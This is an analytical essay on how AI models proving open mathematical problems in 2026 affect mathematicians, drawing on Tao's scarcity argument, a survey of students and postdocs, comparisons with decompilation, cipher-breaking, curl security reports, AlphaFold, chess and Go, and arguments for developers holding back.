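Tao worries that by solving problems quickly, AI companies are using up something the field needs. In his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he distinguishes a project's explicit goal, such as proving a conjecture, from its implicit goals. While trying to prove the conjecture, mathematicians learn how it connects to earlier work, which technique deals with which difficulty, where else those techniques might be useful, and what to ask next. They and the readers of their paper also become better mathematicians. A model can achieve the explicit goal without achieving many of the implicit ones.

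This matters because the explicit goal often has little value by itself. Hardly anyone has a practical need to know how many pairs of points on a sheet of paper can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians spent eighty years on the question largely for what they might learn by working on it.

Tao (2026) argued that mathematicians can run short of good problems even though there are infinitely many questions. He made the argument in posts on 8 September, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but most such questions have no interesting connections to anything else, or are so easy or so hopeless for known techniques that people learn nothing from attempting them. He compared mathematics to a country surrounded by ocean that runs out of drinking water. In this comparison, the good problems are the fresh water, and companies are extracting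 them without replacing them.

Tao then asks how anyone can find the good problems that are left. Some problems must be too hard for any model, since certain questions are undecidable. But nobody can see a clear boundary between the problems AI can solve and the ones it can't. The boundary keeps moving as models improve, and companies obscure it by not disclosing their failures or how they reached their successes. Even Tao has found it hard to guess. According to DeepTech, he estimated that humans and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050, and Alpöge announced the proof a month after he made that estimate.

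On this view, the scarce resource is now a problem that somebody has identified as promising, rather than a proof. If even a rumour about such a problem can set off a huge effort by AI agents, people have a reason to keep promising problems to themselves. Tao fears this could reverse centuries of open science.

The part about failures is probably the easiest to act on. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model attempted before October without a published result would show students which ones that model hadn't solved with that much computing. An overall success rate is much less useful, because models solve more of the open problems in some areas than in others. Xiaolei Wu found that the group theory in the October release covered almost all the major open problems in his field, although the Whitehead conjecture remained open.

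#### Do new results bring new problems?

Critics of the scarcity argument can reply that mathematics has never had a fixed stock of problems, because every important theorem suggests new questions. Some of the 2026 results have already raised such questions. By August, five papers had built on the unit distance result. After Astra showed that a non-sofic group exists, Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom quickly wrote a paper that simplified and built on its argument.

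Thom's account of that paper supports both sides. He told The Washington Post that the model had solved the problem in a very clever way, but that the new concepts came from people engaging with its proof. So AI results can replenish the supply of good problems if people have the time and expertise to understand them. Kun and Thom had both, and the model's proof combined ideas from their own earlier papers. It isn't clear how many of the 372 October results will have readers as well prepared.

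How long the new problems stay open also matters. In a steady state, the number of good problems open at any time equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time each stays open (Little's law in queueing theory). Suppose AI doubles the rate at which good problems appear but cuts the average time they stay open from 20 years to two. The number open at any time then falls by 80%. If a student needs three years to learn an area and make progress in it, most of its problems would close before she is ready.

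October's 7/8 theorem on the Riemann zeta function is an extreme example, because the proof of the full hypothesis superseded it within two months. The few follow-ups so far show that new results can still open new problems. Tao's argument depends mostly on whether humans will get to work on those problems before a model does, which the follow-ups don't show.

A better objection to Tao is that people can learn from a problem after somebody has solved it. Students have always done exercises with known answers, and mathematicians often look for second proofs. One survey respondent recommended giving doctoral students suitable small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. The respondent's own first paper was a simple but tedious calculation, done with an older student as a mentor. Such work could preserve much of the training that Tao wants to protect if departments and journals rewarded it,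 but at present they mainly reward being first.

Open problems also help mathematicians coordinate. Wilton describes them as a resource, built by the community over decades or centuries, that gives it structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Second proofs can't serve that purpose. Mathematicians could choose new goals, but they would need time to agree on them.

### Keeping quiet

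Several of the survey's free responses describe the secrecy that Tao fears. In one, a research group hosted a graduate student from another school and presented work in progress. The group had agreed to work on it in the traditional way, with little AI. Afterwards the visitor sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. The respondent wasn't surprised that a model could solve it, but was unnerved that the visitor had tried without telling them.

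Other respondents said they had become afraid to discuss ongoing work, or more reluctant to share even preprints on social media. One thought authors could no longer include open problems or future directions in a paper. Another explained why partial results had become risky. Researchers who solved half of a problem used to publish that half, claim credit and perhaps attract a collaborator. Now a reader can give the other half to a model and publish the full solution first, which may leave the partial result unpublishable.

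Fear of being beaten to a result can also make people publish too early. DeepTech reports that an Italian mathematician who had worked independently on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript around the time of Alpöge's announcement.

Brandenberger and colleagues published a random selection of about half the free responses. Such accounts can show that some people have stopped sharing ideas, but not how many. A more systematic test would be fairly simple, because many papers end with a list of open questions. If Tao is right, the share of new papers with such a list should have fallen since the summer.

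### What 268 young mathematicians reported

The survey is the best evidence so far on how students and postdocs see these changes. Graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it, having first written a questionnaire for their own department. They thought Fields Medallists and other famous mathematicians, who have secure jobs, had dominated the discussion. The wider survey ran from 17 September to 8 October. About 85% of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. They came from almost 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

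Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives most of the main percentages:

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The first row, which has attracted the most attention, shows that 186 of the 266 respondents thought they had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months. But the question covered only the direction of the change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would have given the same answer as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%.

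Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports a figure closer to an actual loss. While 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, 8%, or roughly 20 people, had decided to do so. That 8% is not trivial for a shift that most respondents had noticed only that summer.

Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as rigorous science. They asked colleagues at other universities to forward it to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats, so nobody can calculate a response rate. People who were upset about AI may have been more willing to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues also say their own opinions may have affected the questions and the choice of groups they contacted, and they ask readers not to overgeneralise from the averages.

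The survey opened nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when feelings were probably strong, and nearly everyone answered before the October release. Respondents may since have become calmer or much more pessimistic.

Respondents with a worse opinion of AI in mathematics tended to tick more concerns, but strain on reviewing and unequal access to computing were among the concerns that respondents with different opinions agreed on most. That agreement is harder to explain by the kind of person who responded. Unequal access already costs some of them money. Of the 181 people who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pockets, and DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents had ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month.

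Respondents also described benefits. Of those who listed their uses of AI, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors and 54% to prove specific results, according to Radar Digital. Some said they understood papers faster or got stuck less often. One had become more productive, able to run several projects at once and think more about the big picture, but also more pessimistic, because they expected a model to overtake them at that too within a year.

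The survey also casts doubt on a popular plan for the profession, in which models prove theorems and humans digest them. More than half of the respondents would not want a career in mathematics if digestion became its main creative task, according to DeepTech. Respondents chose deep understanding and beauty more often than problem-solving as what they liked about mathematics, but some explained that they understand a proof properly only after struggling with the problem themselves. One compared an AI proof to a solid bridge between two mountain peaks, which you can cross without learning why someone built it there. Others doubted that anyone would pay for digestion on a large scale. If they are right, AI creates more work for people who can explain proofs while fewer people want to do that work.

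### Jobs and the next generation

Young mathematicians could lose jobs to AI even if universities still want human mathematicians. Hiring committees treat a theorem as evidence of ability, because until recently only an able person could have proved it. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, wrote that a few months before July, any one of the latest AI results would have earned a young mathematician a tenure-track job. Now a committee can't easily tell how much of a candidate's work a model did. One respondent pointed out that professors who proved their best theorems before 2026 don't face this doubt about their work.

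Money may matter more. Another respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between giving a professor $2,000 worth of tokens and hiring a postdoc for $40,000 a year. A postdoc can teach classes and later become a professor, but an administrator looking at this year's budget may not give that much weight. Almost 70% of respondents worried that funding for basic mathematics was moving to private AI companies, according to DeepTech.

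The people who remain in the field could also be trained less well. Some respondents said that their advisers expected them to use AI heavily, or sent them to a chatbot when they asked for human guidance. One had begun to skip the hard work of following a difficult argument, and found it harder each time to go back to it. Another had been sent AI-generated proofs to check by several professors, and felt demoted from collaborator to checker of a machine's work. Again, nobody knows how common these experiences are.

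Universities don't yet seem to have published counts of mathematics jobs or graduate applications that would show an effect of AI. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* suggests that graduate enrolment could take five to seven years to drop, because tenure, long training and conservative hiring all delay change. The timing is a guess, but such delays mean that stable job numbers in 2027 wouldn't be very reassuring.

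Some warnings are much more dramatic. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk Ken Ono gave at Berkeley two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that the students might be graduating into a profession that didn't exist, which angered the audience. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto has described a worst case in which high-quality mathematical research stops and human expertise disappears entirely. He considers it unlikely, but presented it to persuade mathematicians to act.

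The first real evidence will come from the current round of applications for doctoral and postdoctoral positions. Most of this winter's applicants will have decided to apply after the Navier–Stokes proof, and those who get places will start in autumn 2027. Deadlines were already approaching in October, when Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut wrote *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026) for the blog Proofs and Prompts. He was replying to an anonymous doctoral student, and urged tenured mathematicians in particular to read the student's post because many other students think the same way.

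## Have other fields fared the same way?

AI models disrupted other fields besides mathematics in the autumn of 2026. They overtook hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games and those who break historical ciphers, and they found flaws in open-source software faster than its maintainers could deal with the reports. Biologists who study the shapes of proteins had a similar shock in 2020, as did Go players in 2016 and chess players in 1997. Some of these fields are struggling and others are doing better than before.

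### Why decomp.dev closed

A studio usually sells a game as machine code, which a console can run but people can hardly read. Some hobbyists turn the machine code back into readable source code, which they call decompilation. In the strictest kind, *matching decompilation*, the volunteer has to write C code that compiles to exactly the same instructions as the original, in the same order and using the same registers, according to a Nintendo 64 game project that Willison quotes. A program can compare the two versions, so an AI agent can write code, compile it, see where it differs and try again without asking anyone.

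Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years, according to Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked how much of each game volunteers had finished. On 15 October Encounter announced that the site was shutting down because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken", as Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. The site dated only from 2024, and only its public index is closing, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. The projects it listed can carry on elsewhere, but McClure (2026) wrote in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some decompilation communities had given up.

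Encounter wrote that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra speed up decompilation significantly when people guide them and review their code, but objected to people who copy an unfinished project, have an AI model "finish" it and contribute nothing to the original. Others wait for volunteers to decompile a game and then race to release a barely working PC version. The site's progress bars had motivated volunteers when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but some people now spent tokens just to raise the percentages.

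The mathematics group whose visitor sent it an AI-generated proof had a similar experience. In both cases, people shared unfinished work because they expected help with it, and someone else used a model to finish it.

Players gained from this because decompiled code makes it possible to add widescreen support, higher frame rates and other improvements. Speedrunners search the code for glitches, and archivists use it to recreate code that might otherwise be lost. But some of the quick AI-made ports work only at a basic level and don't let anyone add features, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). Encounter also told visitors that decompilation was mainly research into how the original developers had built games they loved. A compiler can confirm that the code produces the right instructions, but not that the code is clear or that anybody has learned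 from it.

The volunteers also lost some of their reasons to talk to each other, because a beginner with an AI agent has less need to ask for help. One volunteer, a professional programmer, told the newsletter Read Only Memo that decompilation had been baffling at first, but that someone in the community was always ready with the right answers.

Most of this evidence comes from one administrator's statement, and nobody seems to have counted how many volunteers have stopped. The speed of the closure is also a poor guide to how quickly the same could happen in mathematics, because one person can shut a two-year-old website in an afternoon, while salaries, students and teaching duties keep a university department going for years after its members become discouraged.

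### Most of a list of ciphers in a month

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer in Japan, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. People using AI solved most of them between mid-September and mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). One of these people, the AI engineer Carter Church, says he needed to learn very little about code-breaking or the period. GPT-6 Astra took six hours to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which gave the positions of French and allied troops in about two dozen lines. Deciphering it without digital tools could have taken weeks.

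Carter Leffer did even less, only asking GPT-6 Astra whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. According to Schneier (2026), *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, the model picked the most promising message, guessed that it contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row, wrote software to simulate the machine and found the key.

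Anyone can usually check a proposed solution to a cipher, because a wrong key turns a long message into nonsense. With a very short message, though, several keys may produce readable text. In September, Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Anthropic's model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. That cipher is only two lines long, and the first commenter linked to a claimed refutation.

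Tomokiyo was excited about the solutions but had mixed feelings because AI seemed to have found them so easily. A fellow code-breaker told him, "I feel useless." But historians can now read letters that might have stayed unread indefinitely. Church pointed out that many ciphers sit in archives because historians have more important problems to solve.

Code-breakers can still do some of the work around a cipher, such as finding related letters and writing about its history. In February, before the wave of AI solutions, Tomokiyo's blog described how Sergey Ryabov had solved a passage in a 1574 letter from the French ambassador to Denmark (Cryptiana, *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay*, 2026). The passage may have been too short to solve by analysis, so Ryabov looked for other letters and found one from 1578 with the decipherment written in the margin. Tomokiyo then wrote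 an article about the ciphers the ambassador had used over his long career. A model can't find a letter that nobody has photographed, and Tomokiyo thinks some of the remaining ciphers could stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data.

The list is the closest parallel to Tao's worry that mathematicians could run out of good problems. But a solved cipher usually yields just one message, whereas a theorem can lead to new problems. Most of the code-breakers also have other jobs, so their experience can't show what happens to careers.

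### Correct reports can be worse than false ones

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually good records of what AI has done to a small team. In September 2025 the project was getting three or four security reports a week, which seven experienced maintainers assessed, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

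At that time, the problem was false reports. One report, shown in Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU in *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Since April 2019, curl had run a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who find security flaws. It had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but ended the programme on 31 January 2026 to discourage bad reports, as Stenberg explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

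Then the models improved. By October, the made-up reports had been practically gone since spring, wrote Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*. Every one of the hundreds of reports in the preceding few months had involved AI, and they were typically accurate. This made the maintainers' lives harder:

| Period | Security reports to curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week |
| May 2026 | More than one a day on average, and 18 in one 24-hour period |
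| July 2026 | None accepted |
| One week in October 2026 | About 10 a day |

The May average comes from a post by Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), which also mentioned that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. The figure of 18 reports in a day comes from Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. The project had received that many in two months two years earlier. The October rate comes from his email of 24 October and is about 20 times the rate of September 2025, but it covers only about a week.

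A false report wastes time, but a maintainer can close it after discovering that the function it describes doesn't exist. A plausible one takes more work because somebody has to understand it, decide whether the flaw is dangerous or just a bug, and write or review a fix. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing each issue takes hours to days. The number of real vulnerabilities rose as well. In late May the team expected the year's total to reach 55, but by mid-September it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, according to Stenberg's email of 18 September.

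The team first tried a month's break, which Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, so researchers had to hold their findings until August. This self-imposed pause didn't reduce the flow of reports for long. Since 26 October the team has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admitted that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws before a fix comes out, but he saw no way to avoid it. The project also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, much as arXiv limited submissions.

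Some people tell Stenberg to ignore anything that involves AI. He replies that the flaws are real, and that ignoring them would betray the project's users. Some maintainers also sell support for curl, and their contracts require them to keep it secure. The team also can't refuse to list a real vulnerability, because the reporter can appeal and get someone else to list it.

One batch of reports came from an AI developer, at the maintainers' request. On 5 November, Anthropic's free service for scanning important open-source projects sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last was completely wrong, with a suggested patch that would have introduced the flaw it described. Most of the 41 real problems were trivial, and the team was still fixing 11 of them when Stenberg (2026) published *curl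 on OSS-Scanner* two weeks later. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so minor. He also expected that other people with capable models would have found the same flaws if Anthropic hadn't.

Outsiders have also helped fix the code. Aisle, a security firm, reported 160 ordinary bugs to curl, many with patches, and the maintainers began fixing the ones they chose, with no deadline. Joshua Rogers, an Aisle employee, had become the project's fourth most frequent code contributor of the year, according to Stenberg's email of 25 September. curl's users have almost certainly benefited, because many flaws that attackers could have found have been fixed.

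curl answers the question of whether better models would relieve the people who check AI output. For at least one team, they made the load heavier. But the comparison overstates the pressure on mathematicians, who can leave a correct proof unread for a year without putting anyone in danger.

### Biologists got the tool

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape that largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In November 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results.

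Academics who worked on prediction had expected this for two years. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13: "What just happened?"*, written after an earlier version won the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi (2018) described existential angst among them. He adapted by becoming one of the leaders of OpenFold, a project to build a version of AlphaFold that other researchers could retrain and modify.

Most structural biologists had a different experience, because they wanted predictions for their own work. DeepMind published the code in July 2021 along with a free database, which covered more than 200 million proteins a year later. Crystallographers, who work out protein shapes from how crystals scatter X-rays, could use a prediction as a first guess when interpreting their data. Experimental work continued, and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, grew from about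 170,000 structures at the end of 2020 to more than 200,000 in January 2023.

An Innovation Growth Lab analysis, which Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, linked the use of AlphaFold 2 to an increase of over 40% in researchers' submissions of new experimental structures. This may exaggerate the tool's effect, since ambitious and well-funded laboratories were probably quicker to adopt it, but it suggests that the field is growing rather than declining.

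Experiments were still necessary partly because AlphaFold's predictions were imperfect. Terwilliger, Liebschner, Croll and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, compared predictions with maps made directly from X-ray data and found that even some high-confidence predictions were wrong in places.

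Biologists protested when DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without publishing its code, and in November the company released the code for academic use.

Mathematics may not fare as structural biology did, even if developers share their models. A predicted structure gives a biologist a better starting point for finding out how a protein works or designing a drug, whereas a formally checked proof usually completes the mathematician's task. AlphaFold also did only one step of the work, while a general-purpose model can attempt the next research question too. Mathematicians may be more like the people who wrote structure-prediction software before 2020. Some of those people, like AlQuraishi, found new work, but no study seems to have followed the whole group.

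### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but being worse than a machine evidently hasn't put many people off chess. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Not all of them are active players, and the pandemic and a popular television series about chess probably explain much of the recent growth.

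The evidence on players' strength is better in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

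The timing suggests that access to a strong Go program helped players. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang, Kim and Kim, 2025) examined about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the public release of such a program. It found that play improved significantly, especially early in the game, and that younger players improved more. Players couldn't study with AlphaGo itself, but they could use a public program to analyze any position.

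Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player, there was an entity he could not defeat. So a practice can survive, and even improve, while some of its best practitioners lose their reason to continue.

Chess players protected their game by banning the use of computers during games in almost all competitions. The exception is correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and the international federation lets them use computers. Almost all top-level correspondence games now end in draws. Research mathematics is currently more like correspondence chess, because nobody can forbid a rival to use a model on an open problem. Mathematics olympiads are more like ordinary chess, and will probably survive because they can also ban computers.

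Games also differ from mathematics because people can play the same opening again and again, while only the first proof of a theorem counts as a discovery. Chess professionals earn money because audiences and sponsors like to watch people compete, while universities mostly pay mathematicians to teach and produce results.

### What explains the differences

| Field | What software can check | Are members paid? | Who had the AI tool? |
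|---|---|---|---|
| Game decompilation | Whether code matches the original | Mostly no | Anyone with a subscription |
| Historical ciphers | Whether a key fits, if the message is long enough | Mostly no | Anyone with a subscription |
| curl | Whether a bug occurs, but not how much it matters | Some are | Maintainers, reporters and attackers |
| Structural biology | Little without an experiment | Yes | Researchers, from 2021 |
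| Chess and Go | Which move is stronger | A few are | Players, but not during most games |

How quickly models can take over a task seems to depend on whether their work can be checked automatically. Agents overtook decompilers soon after they became good programmers, because they could use the compiler to find their mistakes. But an automatic check is a poor guide to what happens to the field afterwards. Go programs could play against themselves and score every game automatically, and professional Go carried on. Lean already checks mathematical proofs automatically, so models will probably keep producing them quickly, whatever mathematicians decide to do about them.

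Caring more about the activity than the answer is a good defence against disruption only if people can separate their activity from what the machines are doing. Chess players can keep computers out of a game and then play another one. Code-breakers and decompilers also did the work largely for pleasure, but many of them are unhappy. Tomokiyo's readers can't stop someone else from solving the next cipher on the list, and a solved cipher is no longer a mystery. Mathematicians could protect teaching problems and competitions in the way chess players protect their games, but it is much harder to do this with famous conjectures.

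How people adapt depends partly on how they are paid. Biologists had salaries and laboratories, so they could move on to the next question when a model answered the last one. Volunteers lose no income when they stop, but they also have no financial reason to stay once the work is no longer fun. curl's maintainers fall awkwardly between the two, because users depend on them whether or not anyone pays for the extra hours. Mathematicians have salaries, but the young ones still have to compete for permanent jobs by proving theorems first, so they have less time to adapt than their professors.

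Biologists and Go players did well after they got the tool, but access alone hasn't always been enough. The autumn's hobbyists had access too, as did curl's maintainers, who use AI to review code, but neither group could stop other people from using it on their projects. If OpenAI gave its best internal model to every mathematics department, mathematicians would no longer be so far behind the company, but they would probably have even more correct proofs to read.

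Five cases are too few to distinguish between four explanations, particularly when three of the cases are less than a year old. Biologists differed from decompilers in every column of the table, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Chess players have also had nearly 30 years to adjust to one narrow kind of program, whereas a mathematician who moves to a new kind of problem may find that next year's model can solve those problems too.

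## What are the arguments for holding back?

Mathematicians who want AI developers to hold back disagree about how much. The Fields Medallists' full text, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls the companies' use of open problems as benchmarks harmful but makes no specific request, leaving the remedy to whoever controls the technology. AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. Tasmin, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, goes further in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* and calls for a moratorium on asking any model, released or not, to prove a new theorem. The moratorium would apply to mathematicians as well as companies.

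The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which launched in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, asks its members to make promises based on a similar view. Every member publicly promises not to work for AI companies and not to publish model-generated text. Members can also promise to abstain from AI in core mathematical activities. On 21 October, the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom had pledged to do their research without AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

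These promises restrain the members, not the developers. Tasmin's first essay, *Mathematicians need to act*, argues that a boycott might still work because AI companies need mathematicians to check proofs, write them up and lend them prestige. The companies needed this help more in May 2026, when OpenAI asked outside experts to check the unit distance proof. When Anthropic published its answer to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December 2026, its own researchers and proof checkers had already confirmed it. If mathematicians are losing this leverage, they will have to rely more on persuading developers, or the governments that could regulate them.

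### Answers without understanding

The most common argument starts from what a field is for:

1. The purpose of mathematical research is human understanding, and solving problems is mainly a means to it.
2. When models solve problems in bulk, people end up understanding less than if they had solved fewer problems themselves.
3. The extra answers aren't useful enough in other ways to make up for this.
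4. So developers should hold back from solving a field's problems in bulk.

The medallists make the first claim and warn of the second. They write that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until a student could read it in a textbook. Tasmin defends the second claim by arguing that mathematics would become like Latin if mathematicians only read what models produced. People study Latin but no longer speak it, Tasmin says, and they don't learn dead languages very well.

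The third premise often goes unstated, but Tasmin supports it with an analysis by her friend Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. A doctor who could diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately, by using an AI tool ought to use it. An artist who could finish a commission in a day instead of a week has no such clear duty, and Tasmin and Goh think mathematicians are usually more like the artist. The argument therefore gives biologists little reason to do without a model that predicts protein shapes, even if the people who used to predict them lose their vocation.

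Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, rejects the first premise as a description of the whole profession. He places mathematicians on a spectrum, from those who mainly want to understand things and solve problems to get there, to those who mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps. He didn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament was wrong. But his objection doesn't help developers much, because someone who loves solving problems probably loses more when a model gets there first than someone who would be happy to read the solution. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and the models have removed one of the main motivations for his own group's work on automatic theorem proving.

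The second premise is easier to attack. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Litt, in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), thinks human understanding can deepen even as new results depend on it less. But he thinks this understanding could plausibly stall if universities don't adapt, so his optimism depends on reforms that have barely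 started.

Tasmin thinks the strongest reply to her argument is that a ban on using models might reduce human understanding, perhaps enormously, because people could also learn from what the models discover. She first answers that if mathematics shrinks to a hobby, it hardly matters how far research has advanced. She then concedes that mathematicians won't make the most progress possible without models, and bases her case on a moral objection to the companies. She thinks it is irresponsible to try to build AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, and that every important theorem a model proves makes its developer richer and more influential.

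That objection is a reason not to build such models at all, and it would apply even if mathematics were thriving. Anyone who accepts it doesn't need the argument about understanding. That argument matters to people who reject the objection, and it depends on whether people understand more or less mathematics after a year of abundant proofs, which nobody has measured.

### Nobody asked the mathematicians

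The argument from consent applies regardless of what mathematics is for. A developer decides when and how fast to take on a field's problems. It gets publicity and a better product, while people in the field bear most of the loss. It is wrong to impose a serious loss on others for your own benefit without their consent, so developers should hold back until the field agrees.

The loss can be serious even for someone with a secure job. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, said the October release had "annihilated" his research field, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). Karthik Ganapathy, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told UC San Diego that generations of mathematicians often set a field's direction through years of thought, and that intervention by AI companies challenges their autonomy.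 The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done".

OpenAI had consulted AGMAI, but about how to publish results it already had. Tasmin would have preferred mathematicians to decide whether to try AI models on a problem in the first place. If a field had spent 80 years on a famous conjecture and 60% of its members wanted to try the models, they would go ahead together, much as astronomers pool their money for a telescope. Tasmin might vote with the 40%, but she would see nothing wrong with the decision because mathematicians had made it.

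Training data also raises the issue of consent. Tasmin writes that many researchers published their work for humanity as a whole, without expecting companies to use it to build models that would disrupt research. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, is more positive about models' reliance on human work. He thinks mathematicians could take communal pride in a model's good ideas, and saw support for this in how much credit Buckmaster gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the ideas behind the Euler proof.

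The obvious reply is that nobody has ever needed permission to prove a theorem. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, notes that mathematicians chose the Millennium problems, offered a million dollars for each and never excluded computers. Grigori Perelman solved one of them alone, without asking for the profession's consent, and it awarded him a Fields Medal. Gans also says, wrongly, that no one complained about the companies' efforts until they succeeded. The Leiden Declaration had warned in June that companies threatened the field's autonomy.

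Tasmin has the same difficulty. Nobody does anything wrong when one mathematician proves a statement before another, but Tasmin thinks something has gone wrong if the first one wins by asking a model. She admits that she may not be able to give a coherent moral theory that separates the two cases.

The difference may be scale. Perelman solved one problem, whereas OpenAI tried about 4,000 and published results on 372 of them in a day. Researchers expect others to solve a problem before them sometimes, but a competitor that can work on every problem at once changes their job. It seems reasonable to expect such a competitor to consult the people affected first.

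It is harder to argue that mathematicians should have a veto, partly because they disagree with one another. More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' statement by 16 September, while Gowers and others publicly declined to sign. A vote among mathematicians would also leave out engineers and scientists who might use the results. And a majority could use a veto to stop the minority from learning an answer they had wanted for decades.

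### The duties of a researcher

Researchers are expected to cite the work they use, disclose their methods, correct their mistakes and explain their results well enough for others to build on them. A company that publishes theorems is taking part in research, so it has the same duties. If it can't fulfil them for a result, it should hold that result back until it can.

The Leiden Declaration asks that industry collaborations meet academic standards, a request that rests on this idea. Leiden University (2026) explains that individual researchers may be too weak to insist on such standards with powerful companies, so institutions should support them with legal advice and codes of conduct. The medallists add that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work.

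Companies have also been slow to share their methods. In 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof model had solved three difficult competition problems, but it didn't publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, Scientific American reported. That delayed anyone who wanted to build on the work.

OpenAI seems to accept at least part of this argument, since it defended its August papers as meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. In a reply to the medallists published in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, considers it naive to expect corporations to share mathematicians' purposes. He may be right about how corporations will behave, but that doesn't excuse a company from standards it claims to meet.

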